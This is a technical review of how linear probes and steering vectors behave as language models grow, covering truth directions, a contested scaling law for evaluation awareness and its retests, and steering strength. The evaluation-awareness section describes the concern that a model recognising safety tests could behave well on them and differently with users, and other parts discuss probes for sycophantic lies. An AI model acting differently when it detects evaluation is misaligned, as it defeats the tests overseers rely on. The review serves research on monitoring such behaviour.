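| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

The larger model does better in both families. Bao and colleagues attribute this to general capability, and the comparison between families supports them. Llama 3.1 8B has the same width and depth as Llama 2 7B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, and it did as well as Llama 2 13B. Better training can apparently improve results as much as extra parameters do.

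A threshold of 0.5 is very low, though. If success on each topic were a coin toss, a model would succeed on four or more of the six about a third of the time. It would fail on all six only one time in 64, so the 7B result suggests that the model's probes were classifying negated statements backwards rather than at random.

The choice of layer could also explain some of the trend. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on new cities from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10 but high in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and a direction that keeps its sign explained about 10%. By layer 12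 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the direction that keeps its sign explained more.

Bao and colleagues read this model at layer 12 or 13, in the middle of that changeover. They chose layers by how well true and false statements separated relative to the spread within each class, which doesn't test whether the separation holds when statements are negated. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues found good transfer to negated statements about cities. The 8B model may therefore have failed on some topics because its common truth direction forms in later layers, not because it lacks one. The choice of layer was even less certain in Llama 2 7B, where only the Spanish translations showed a clear peak.

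*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, also reports evidence of a common direction in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The average of the plain and negated truth directions scored 0.954 on negated statements about facts not used in the fitting. The cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.415. This corresponds to b ≈ 1.6 in the two-feature example, well into the range where a probe trained on plain statements classifies negated ones backwards.

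If this result holds up, a model doesn't need to be large to have a direction that separates true from false for both plain and negated statements. The strength of this direction relative to features that reverse under negation may change with model size, which would affect whether a narrow training set is enough to find it.

### Questions, counting and arithmetic

Bao and colleagues also tested transfer to "and" and "or" statements and to question answering, but only in Llama 3.1 8B, so these results don't show whether transfer changes with model size. The probes worked on both kinds of compound statement, though less well on "or" for three of the topics. Probes trained on simple statements separated right from wrong answers to MMLU exam questions better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

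A probe can transfer to new statements and still have limited practical value. Bao and colleagues had the model answer trivia questions and used a probe to filter the answers. The filter kept 80% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 55% overall to 64% among those kept. These figures imply that it kept about 93% of the right answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

Probes transferred much less well to statements that require several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these in Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained some information about whether the count was right. A probe trained on statements listing two cities scored only 0.57 on those listing five. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums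 with two or three, even though they transferred to simple facts about cities with a mean AUROC of 0.96.

Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. They tested Llama models of 3B and 8B and Gemma 2 models of 2B and 9B, and warn that larger models may behave differently. A 70B model might well count five cities more reliably than an 8B one, and its activations would then contain more information about truth for a probe to detect.

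### Unfamiliar wording

The main evidence against a benefit from size comes from Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, translating them into French or Spanish, or putting them in the word order used by Yoda from *Star Wars*. For each alteration, they measured how improbable the new text was to the model and how well a probe could separate true statements from false ones.

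Separability fell in every model and dataset as the text became less familiar. Among the Llama 3 chat models (1B, 3B, 8B and 70B), Haller and colleagues found signs that it fell more steeply in larger models.

This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so they measured whether truth was still readable, not whether an old probe carried over. Their comparison across model sizes also used a small neural network and the model's own true-or-false answers rather than a linear probe. A steeper fall can also come from a higher starting point. If a large model's AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.75 while a small one's drops from 0.80 to 0.65, the large model's falls further but is still higher on the altered text. For someone choosing a model to monitor, the AUROC on altered text matters more than the size of the drop.

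### General and specific truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specialized truth directions. In their account, some directions work for nearly every kind of truth, some for a few kinds, and others for only one.

They tested this mainly on the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, with five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fiction, and ethics. They also built two datasets of lies. In the sycophancy set, the model answers a science question, then changes its answer after a supposed expert states a different one. In the inverted set, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie because it breaks the user's expectation.

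Probes trained on any of the five types transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. On the inverted set, a probe that tracked only literal truth should score near 0 and one that tracked honesty near 1, so these probes tracked neither cleanly.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a common direction existed even though most probes trained on a single dataset had missed it, as in the two-feature example. Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer is not good evidence that a general truth direction is absent. However, a probe fitted to all the known kinds of lie may still miss a new kind.

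They could predict transfer almost perfectly from a weighted cosine similarity between probes:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on datasets A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If one probe is nearly perfect on a dataset, another whose scores correlate strongly with it must do well too. The finding still matters for comparisons between models, since two truth directions can look almost perpendicular by ordinary cosine similarity and nevertheless rank statements in much the same order.

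Ying and colleagues tested interventions only in Llama 3.1 8B, on factual questions. They measured how much each intervention changed the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93, so neither had much effect. A general direction may be useful for detecting falsehoods but a poor way to make a model more truthful.

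They also compared models of different sizes. The 8B chat model showed a similar pattern of transfer to the 70B one, including the failure on sycophantic lies. The table gives the AUROC on sycophantic lies for probes trained on the other types of truth, leaving out ethics:

| Llama model | Before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Increasing the model size almost ninefold changed the AUROC by at most 0.03, while chat training lowered it by 0.12 to 0.15. Ying and colleagues found the same effect of chat training in a 3B Llama model, but in 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models they found it only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. For this kind of lie, a probe's performance on a small base model would poorly predict its performance on a large chat model, mainly because of the chat training.

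## A claimed scaling law for evaluation awareness and its retest

A language model is evaluation-aware to the extent that it can tell a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers worry about this because a model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently with real users. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used linear probes to look for this distinction inside models from four families, and reported that the signal grows with model size as a power law. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Manek applied almost the same probe to fewer families at more sizes and found no smooth rise in any family.

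### From 203 prompt pairs to one score

Both studies follow Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who worked with a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. The method has four steps:

1. Start with 203 pairs of short exchanges. In a typical pair, a user asks whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation and offers the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The assistant answers A in one copy and B in the other.
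2. At each layer, compute the difference-in-means direction from answers that indicate deployment to answers that indicate evaluation, using the activation at the answer token, and scale it to length 1.
3. Run the model on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half of these prompts come from evaluations and half from deployment.
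4. Project the activation at every token of a prompt onto the direction, average the results to get the prompt's score, and compute the AUROC.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer was the 23rd of 80, with an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues also ranked the prompts by length, which gave 0.584, and by the number of special characters, which gave 0.598. Surface differences between the two halves of the test set alone can therefore produce an AUROC of about 0.6.

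### The case for a power law

Chaudhary and colleagues took the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5 and proposed that this distance grows with the number of parameters N:

|AUROC − 0.5| = cNᵃ

An AUROC of 0.3 therefore counts the same as 0.7. This makes sense if the sign of the direction is arbitrary, but it also lets noise raise the score. A model with 32 layers and no signal would score about 0.07 at its best layer if the errors at different layers were independent.

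The paper shows a smoothed trend line through a scatter plot, but gives no exponent or measure of fit. A power law also can't hold indefinitely, because AUROC's distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and 0.316 at 70 billion, the exponent would be about 0.25, and the law would predict a perfect AUROC at roughly 450 billion parameters and impossible values beyond that. This is a problem because Chaudhary and colleagues recommend using the law to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

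Chaudhary and colleagues describe 15 models from four families, from 0.27B to 70B parameters. They name only ten outside Qwen: five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two each of Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Five Qwen models would bring the total to 15, but the main analysis leaves Qwen out. Of the families that remain, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and they call its largest model, the 27B, an outlier. The curve includes only one model above 27B, a Llama model.

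Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B. The scores didn't rise with size, and the best layers were in different places than in the other families. They excluded the family, citing earlier work that found signs of contamination, meaning Qwen models may have seen test data during training. Manek points out that this evidence came from maths benchmarks, not SAD. Excluding a family partly because it doesn't follow the trend makes the trend look more general than it is.

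### Eleven models in three families

Manek tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. He also asked each model directly whether each SAD prompt came from an evaluation or deployment. The table gives his results, along with a standard error for each AUROC computed from the test set size.

| Model | AUROC at best layer | Standard error | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
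|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.026 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.023 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.023 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.026 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.024 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.024 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.027 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
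| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.028 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.018 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.026 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

As models grow, AUROC rises and falls in Qwen and falls steadily in Gemma 2. The smaller Llama model has the highest AUROC of all the models, but two Llama sizes are too few to show a trend.

When models come from different families, the choice of models can produce almost any curve. Scores rise steadily with size from 0.711 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 0.756 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.816 for Llama 3.3 70B (tested by Nguyen and colleagues). But they fall steeply from 0.873 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.792 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.586 for Gemma 2 27B. Both curves mix the effect of size with differences between developers in training data, architecture and chat training.

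### How much of the pattern is noise

For an AUROC of A, measured on n examples per class, a common approximation for the standard error is

SE = √([A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 200 prompts per class and an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and the standard error is 0.024.

The Qwen 14B and 32B models differ by exactly that much. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.035, so the gap could easily be noise. Both models were tested on the same prompts, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the difference more reliable. But the correlation would have to be almost 0.9 for the gap to be significant.

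Gemma's fall from 0.756 to 0.586 is about 4.6 standard errors, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain it. The drop of 0.102 between Qwen 3B and 7B is 2.9 standard errors, but that overstates the evidence because it is the largest of the 15 pairwise gaps between the six Qwen models. Still, a test of whether all six have the same true AUROC gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the models probably differ, though not in order of size.

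Manek's results are good evidence against a smooth law that covers every family, but weaker evidence that size makes no difference in Qwen. A straight line fitted to the six Qwen scores against the logarithm of parameter count has a slope of −0.01 per tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.08, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

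The standard errors reflect only variation from the choice of test prompts. They don't account for variation from the 203 pairs or from each model's training run, or for the upward bias from reporting the best layer.

### Late layers in small models, early layers in large ones

Manek mainly emphasizes the position of the best layer. In Qwen, it is near the end of the 1.5B and 3B models, in the middle of the 7B model and at the very start of the 14B and 32B models. In Gemma 2, it moves from near the end of the 2B and 9B models to about a third of the way through the 27B model. The smallest Qwen model doesn't fit this shift toward earlier layers, and neither do the two Llama models, which have their best layers in the middle.

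The two studies agree on at least one of these results, the best layer of Qwen 2.5 32B. Chaudhary and colleagues found it to be layer 2, which matches the relative depth of 0.03 that Manek reports. They treated this as an anomaly, while he treats it as part of the pattern.

Manek suggests that small models may detect tests from local cues that become separable only after a lot of processing, while large models may represent the context more abstractly from early on. He is cautious because a probe can't show what a model uses. But the way the direction is built suggests a simpler explanation for the earliest layers.

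By his description, he counts layers from 1 and records activations before each layer's attention step. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 means layer 1, where an activation is still just the vector that the model looked up for the token. If every pair uses the letters A and B, the answer tokens at that point differ only in their letter. Suppose that k of the 203 evaluation answers are A and the rest are B. With e_A and e_B for the two letters' vectors, the difference in means is

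((2k − 203) / 203) × (e_A − e_B)

Nguyen and colleagues balanced the letters so that the direction wouldn't simply separate A from B, but 203 is odd, so the balance can't be perfect. The factor is 1/203 when k = 102 and −1/203 when k = 101, and scaling the direction to length 1 removes the factor's small size but keeps its sign. The score of 0.754 would then reflect how the words in the prompts happen to line up with the difference between two letters, rather than any representation of context. This calculation applies only to layer 1, so it doesn't explain the early peak in the 32B model, where one layer has already processed the text.

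The best layer can also be unstable. If a model has two peaks of nearly equal height, one early in the network and one late, a small change in either can move the best layer from one peak to the other.

### What the direction may be missing

A direction's score on SAD may be a poor guide to how separable the two kinds of prompt are. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) also trained a logistic regression probe on SAD prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out ones. The probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at every level of rewriting, while the 203-pair direction scored only about 0.7 on Gemma 2 9B. The disputed scaling law therefore seems to describe how well one narrow training set transfers to SAD, and provides little evidence about whether the information is linearly readable.

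Transfer may be poor partly because the direction comes from a single answer token, while the score averages over every token of prompts that contain no such answer. Manek warns that this makes the sign of the score hard to interpret. He reports the highest AUROC across layers and mentions no adjustment for values below 0.5. If a layer of Gemma 2 27B had an AUROC of 0.2, Chaudhary and colleagues would count its distance from 0.5, which is 0.3, as a strong signal, but the layer wouldn't affect a simple maximum. This difference could explain some of the disagreement between the studies.

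The test set raises a separate concern because evaluation prompts often look different from real requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from user conversations. The probe labelled 94.5% of user requests as evaluations after they were rewritten as benchmark-style questions. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the rigid format, had almost no effect on its labels.

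Devbunova then trained a second probe on data that mixed format and context, which reduced the error from 94.5% to 7.2%. This may not show that the second probe detects context, because its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise each source. Devbunova also trained on benchmark questions directly, whereas the direction in the scaling studies comes from pairs that share a question. Format is more likely to affect those studies through the SAD prompts. Gemma 2 27B's score of 0.586 is no better than the score from counting special characters.

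Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 20B with three chat templates, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's. The default template gave a much higher peak than the other two.

### Checks for contamination

If Qwen had memorised SAD, that would be a reason to exclude it. Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 SAD questions and compared its continuations with the real endings. The overlap was between 0.114 and 0.158 for every model on a scale from 0 to 1, with no clear difference between Qwen and the rest.

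He also compared how predictable 100 of the SAD prompts and 100 similar items from the same benchmark were to each model. Memorised text should be more predictable, but the SAD prompts were less predictable than the comparison items for every model. This check is weaker than the first because the comparison items share some text with the SAD prompts, and memorising both would hide the effect. The checks don't support excluding Qwen, though they can't rule out that it learned about AI evaluations more generally from its training text.

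### Replications

Nayan and colleagues provide the best independent check because they used the same kind of direction and the same SAD prompts as the original study. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) also reports results for two of the models, though Maheep Chaudhary worked on the original study too.

| Model | Manek | Nayan and colleagues | Singh and Chaudhary |
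|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.860 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.696 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.687 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.707 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | – | 0.680 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | – | 0.755 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 0.810 | – |

The two studies' results agree closely for Llama, including the surprising advantage of the 1B model, but differ for Gemma 2. AUROC falls from the 2B to the 9B model in Manek's study but rises slightly in Nayan and colleagues'. Manek found the best layer of the 9B model near the end of the network, while Nayan and colleagues found it near the start. Since the test prompts were the same, the difference probably comes from details such as the chat template, the exact token or the version of the model. Nayan and colleagues used chat versions, but Manek doesn't say which he used.

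In Gemma 3, AUROC rises from 0.680 at 1B to 0.810 at 12B, a difference of nearly four standard errors. This supports the original claim, at least up to 12B, in the one family where Chaudhary and colleagues tested several sizes. The fall in Gemma 2 and the late-to-early shift in depth both need another replication before we can put much confidence in them.

Singh and Chaudhary don't test Qwen, and they repeat the claim that evaluation awareness scales predictably. They add a new argument that small models recognise tests by format and larger ones also use context. They asked models to explain their guesses, and another model sorted the explanations. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5B, but about 60% at 12B to 14B. Models may not report their real reasons, and small ones are also worse at explaining themselves. But if the shift is real,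 the trend on SAD depends partly on how much of the difference between its prompts is in format.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a different direction from 16 pairs of prompts that introduce either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested it on prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK and from real conversations. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, which ranged from 7B to 49B, while random directions stayed near 0.5. This is good evidence that the distinction is readable beyond SAD. The study adds little about the effect of size because it includes only two pairs of models from the same family, Qwen3 8B and 32B and Olmo3 7B and 32B. Heidari and colleagues still cite the 2025 scaling law as a finding and don't mention the retest.

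### What models answer when asked

A high probe score doesn't mean a model will recognise a test when asked. In Manek's results, Llama 3.2 1B has the highest AUROC but answers at chance, and it gives a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Qwen 1.5B and 3B have the best probes in their family and also answer at chance. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy is −0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

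The gap is smaller than it looks because AUROC and accuracy are on different scales. If the scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to an accuracy of 68%. A model that ranks prompts well can still score only 50% if it answers "evaluation" to nearly all of them. Manek used one wording of the question, and another might have given different accuracies.

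Nayan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a larger sample. They asked 37 models to classify 500 conversations, and the results had a rank correlation of −0.11 with the probe scores on SAD. The models' own classifications improved with size, but only by about 0.07 AUROC per tenfold increase in parameters. Chat training raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, so it could matter more than a tenfold increase in size.

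Heidari and colleagues searched models' responses for unprompted signs of evaluation awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK prompts contained none, and the correlation between a prompt's probe score and the awareness in the response never exceeded 0.19. In most models, this correlation was no better than that of a random direction. A probe signal that grows with model size would therefore not show that larger models notice tests more often in practice.

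### A scaling law that holds within families

Probe performance can follow a power law, but detecting it requires good enough data. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on six tasks, including truth, sycophancy and harmful requests, with up to a million labels per task. They tested 20 models from five families, including seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 from 0.5B to 72B. Each test set had 36,000 examples, 90 times as many as the SAD test.

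They measured the probe's error, 1 − AUROC, which is a better quantity for a power law than the distance from 0.5 because it can keep shrinking without passing a limit. For true and false statements in Qwen 2.5, a probe that reads all layers had an error of about

E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

with N in billions of parameters. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the 0.5B model to 0.056 in the 72B model. A linear probe on the last token also followed a power law, with different constants.

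Each family had its own slope. With the probe that reads all layers, a tenfold increase in size cuts the error by about 60% in Qwen3.5 but only about 21% in Ministral 3, so a single curve would not fit both. Wu and Wei also fitted the law to the smaller models in each family and used it to predict the error of the next larger one. Their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases.

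Probes on Qwen 2.5 can therefore improve with model size. A small training set also seems unlikely to have hidden an advantage for the larger models, since on the truth task the 72B model needed only 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while the 0.5B model needed 8,200. The results more likely differ because Wu and Wei trained and tested on the same kind of example, whereas the evaluation-awareness direction has to transfer from questions about being tested to ordinary prompts.

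## How strongly concept directions change outputs as models grow

A concept can become easier to decode from a larger model without gaining influence over what the model writes. Steering tests this influence, but results differ on how it changes with model size. In one study, the effect shrank as Llama 2 models grew. In another, the peak effect was the same in Llama 3 8B and 70B, and in a third, the effect was larger in four Pythia models than in the smallest one tested. Much of the disagreement could come from how researchers set the steering strength.

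### Steering step by step

The most common method works like this:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in the concept, such as one multiple-choice question with two different answers.
2. Compute the difference-in-means direction θ from the activations at the last token, at one layer.
3. Run the model on a new prompt. At the same layer, replace each activation x with x + αθ and let the later layers continue as usual.
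4. Compare the output with what the model produces when α is 0.

The coefficient α sets how strongly the concept direction is applied, and a negative value pushes the output away from the concept. For multiple-choice questions, the effect is the change in how often the model picks the answer that matches the concept. For free text, researchers usually have another language model score how strongly the concept appears.

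*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) covers 150 concepts in three models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters and reports that steering success rises and then falls as α increases. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the same inverted U for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, while the coherence of the text fell steadily over the whole range.

### Why effect sizes are hard to compare

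Because of layer normalisation, the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation's. Suppose we add a vector of length 10 to a perpendicular activation of length 50. After the sum is rescaled to length 1, its component along the added vector is 0.196. If the activation has length 100, the component is 0.100. Wider models often have longer activations, so a vector of fixed length can have less effect as models grow.

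The coefficient also depends on how the researcher made the vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, directions from probes needed coefficients about 20 times as large as those for difference-in-means directions to have a similar effect. Even with one method, the same strength can have a larger effect for some concepts than for others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes this to how closely each concept's direction aligns with the model's output layer, and uses one global threshold to set a different strength for each concept.

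The best layer differs between models as well, so steering every model at layer 15 would favour whichever model that layer suits.

How much steering changes an answer's probability depends on how likely the answer already was, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer, its probability rises from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. A larger model that already gives the answer nearly every time will seem hard to steer, even if the vector shifts the log-odds as much as it does in a smaller model.

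Effect sizes don't measure the side effects of steering. In Bas and Novak's tests, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B also followed instructions less well at high steering strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares 23 methods on two models and finds that no activation steering method achieved a better trade-off between effect and side effects than prompting.

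### A weaker effect in larger Llama 2 models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models on multiple-choice questions about a single behaviour, refusal. They added the vector at one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in how often the models chose the matching answer. The best layers were at a relative depth of about 0.4. They summarised the peak effect y as

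y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B.

Ali and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants to only three models, so a close fit is no evidence that the relationship is exponential. A probability also can't change by more than 1, but the formula gives a y above 1 for every model below about 2.3 billion parameters. At 1 billion parameters, y would be 1.66.

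More than 90% of the decline comes between 7B and 13B, and the 13B and 70B models differ by only 0.01. The difference-in-means truth directions described earlier also had similar average effects in those two models, apart from one training set. The 7B model was therefore easier to steer than the other two, which is a better description of the result than a steady decline with size.

Choosing the best layer shouldn't have caused the decline, since the 70B model has 80 layers to choose from and the 7B model has 32. But Ali and colleagues used one strength throughout and left larger vectors to future work. They also scaled each vector to the average length of the pair differences, which may lengthen it by different amounts in different models. For example, if the pair differences share a part of length 3 and have unrelated parts of length 4 at right angles to it, each difference has length 5,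 and the scaled vector is 1.67 times as long as the difference in means. If the unrelated parts have length 3, it is 1.41 times as long.

They suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. If so, a stronger vector might restore the effect.

### The same peak at higher strengths in Llama 3

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied steering strength from −10 to +10 in Llama 3 8B and 70B. They used multiple-choice questions about personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as honesty, and averaged the results over the behaviours. Steering made answers that matched the target behaviour more common at strengths between 0 and about +2 in the 8B model, and between 0 and about +6 in the 70B model. Both models reached the same peak, and the 70B curve looked like the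 8B curve stretched over a wider range of strengths.

A study that used only one strength would have missed this. Suppose that the effect follows a parabola, with its peak in the middle of each model's useful range:

| Strength | Effect in 8B, as a share of its peak | Effect in 70B, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% |
| 1 | 100% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 89% |
| 3 | below 0% | 100% |

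At strength 1, the larger model seems much harder to steer. At strength 2, it seems much easier.

The same kind of stretch could explain at least part of the decline in Llama 2. With this parabola, and assuming that strength 1 was no higher than the 7B model's best strength, the 70B model's useful range would have to be 2.6 to 4.6 times as wide as the 7B model's. A threefold stretch, as in Llama 3, would fit. The 13B model's decline is harder to explain this way, because its useful range would have to be 2.3 to 4.0 times as wide as the 7B model's even though it has less than twice as many parameters. A different baseline or noise may have contributed to that decline.

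It isn't clear what causes the stretch. Longer activations alone wouldn't cause it, because Hao and colleagues multiplied the difference in means itself, which grows along with the activations. The difference may be a smaller share of the activation's length in the 70B model. The number of later layers may also matter. *Steering off Course* (2025) lists 32 layers for Llama 3 8B and 80 for 70B, and Hao and colleagues found that the best layers were 15 and 29, respectively. The vector therefore passes through about three times as many later layers in the 70B model. This fits Ali and colleagues' suggestion, but two models are too few to test it.

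Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better. When they gave the models a new set of questions and increased the strength in either direction, coherence fell much more slowly at 70B. The judge was Llama 3 70B itself, which might prefer its own style of writing. Their results on MMLU, however, point the other way. These are the changes in score at strength +2, by the number of examples used to make the vector:

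| Examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 8 | +3.3% | −12.4% |
| 34 | +3.4% | −8.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

The 70B model lost more MMLU accuracy than the 8B model in every row, at a steering strength well inside its useful range. The scores come from MMLU's small development set, so the 8B model's gains of 3 or 4% could be noise. Still, a steered model can write coherently and answer exam questions less accurately, so the coherence scores don't establish that steering does less harm overall at 70B.

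The equal peaks appeared only on the kind of question that Hao and colleagues used to make the vectors. On the new questions, steering had no clear effect on behaviour in either model.

### Five Pythia models

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* covers more sizes, and uses simpler concepts such as "Europe or Asia" and "metal or wood". Each has two possible answers of one token. The study makes a difference-in-means direction for one answer, adds it to prompts where the other answer is correct, and records the increase in the target token's probability. These are its results for 23 concepts in Pythia:

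| Measure | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean increase in target probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Mean output alignment | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts classed as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The paper describes a 3.4-fold increase in the effect, from 0.011 to 0.037. This is correct for the smallest and largest models, but the 410M model has the largest effect. Without the 160M model, the effect shows no sign of growing with model size. The 1B model's dip may come from its unusual number format and shallow design, so it should also be given little weight.

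The number of steerable concepts rises more steadily and levels off after 2.8B. A concept counts as steerable here if its output alignment exceeded 0.1 at some layer, so the count includes every concept predicted to be steerable, whether or not steering it works.

Output alignment (A_lin) is the proportion of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score under a technique called the logit lens. This technique skips the layers after a chosen middle layer and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to that layer's activation, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", "France" would have to get the highest score.

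This measure is plausibly linked to steering because the residual stream carries an added vector forward to the output. If W is the output matrix, adding θ changes the token scores by roughly Wθ, ignoring normalisation and the effects of later layers. If that raises the target's score by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the target's odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If Wθ mainly raises unrelated tokens, the target gains little. In Gemma 2 2B, the target token for the odd-even number direction ranked below 13,000th in a vocabulary of about 256,000. Steering along that direction raised the target's probability by less than 0.01, although A_lin was 0.27.

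In five models from several families, each tested on 23 or 24 concepts, the rank correlation between peak A_lin and the steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B (nine concepts) and 0.84 in Llama 8B (14 concepts).

The Pythia comparison could hide a benefit from size for two reasons. It adds the difference-in-means vector without testing a range of strengths separately for each model, so the larger models may have needed a higher strength. Larger models are also likely to be more confident in the correct answer, and steering has to overcome that confidence to make the target answer likely. The vector could therefore raise the target answer's log-odds more in a larger model but raise its probability by the same amount.

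### Accurate probes that don't predict steering

The same study trained logistic regression probes at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probes scored above 93% on held-out prompts even at the first layers, where steering had no effect. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", steering raised the target's probability by 0.004 at the layer with the most accurate probe and by 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

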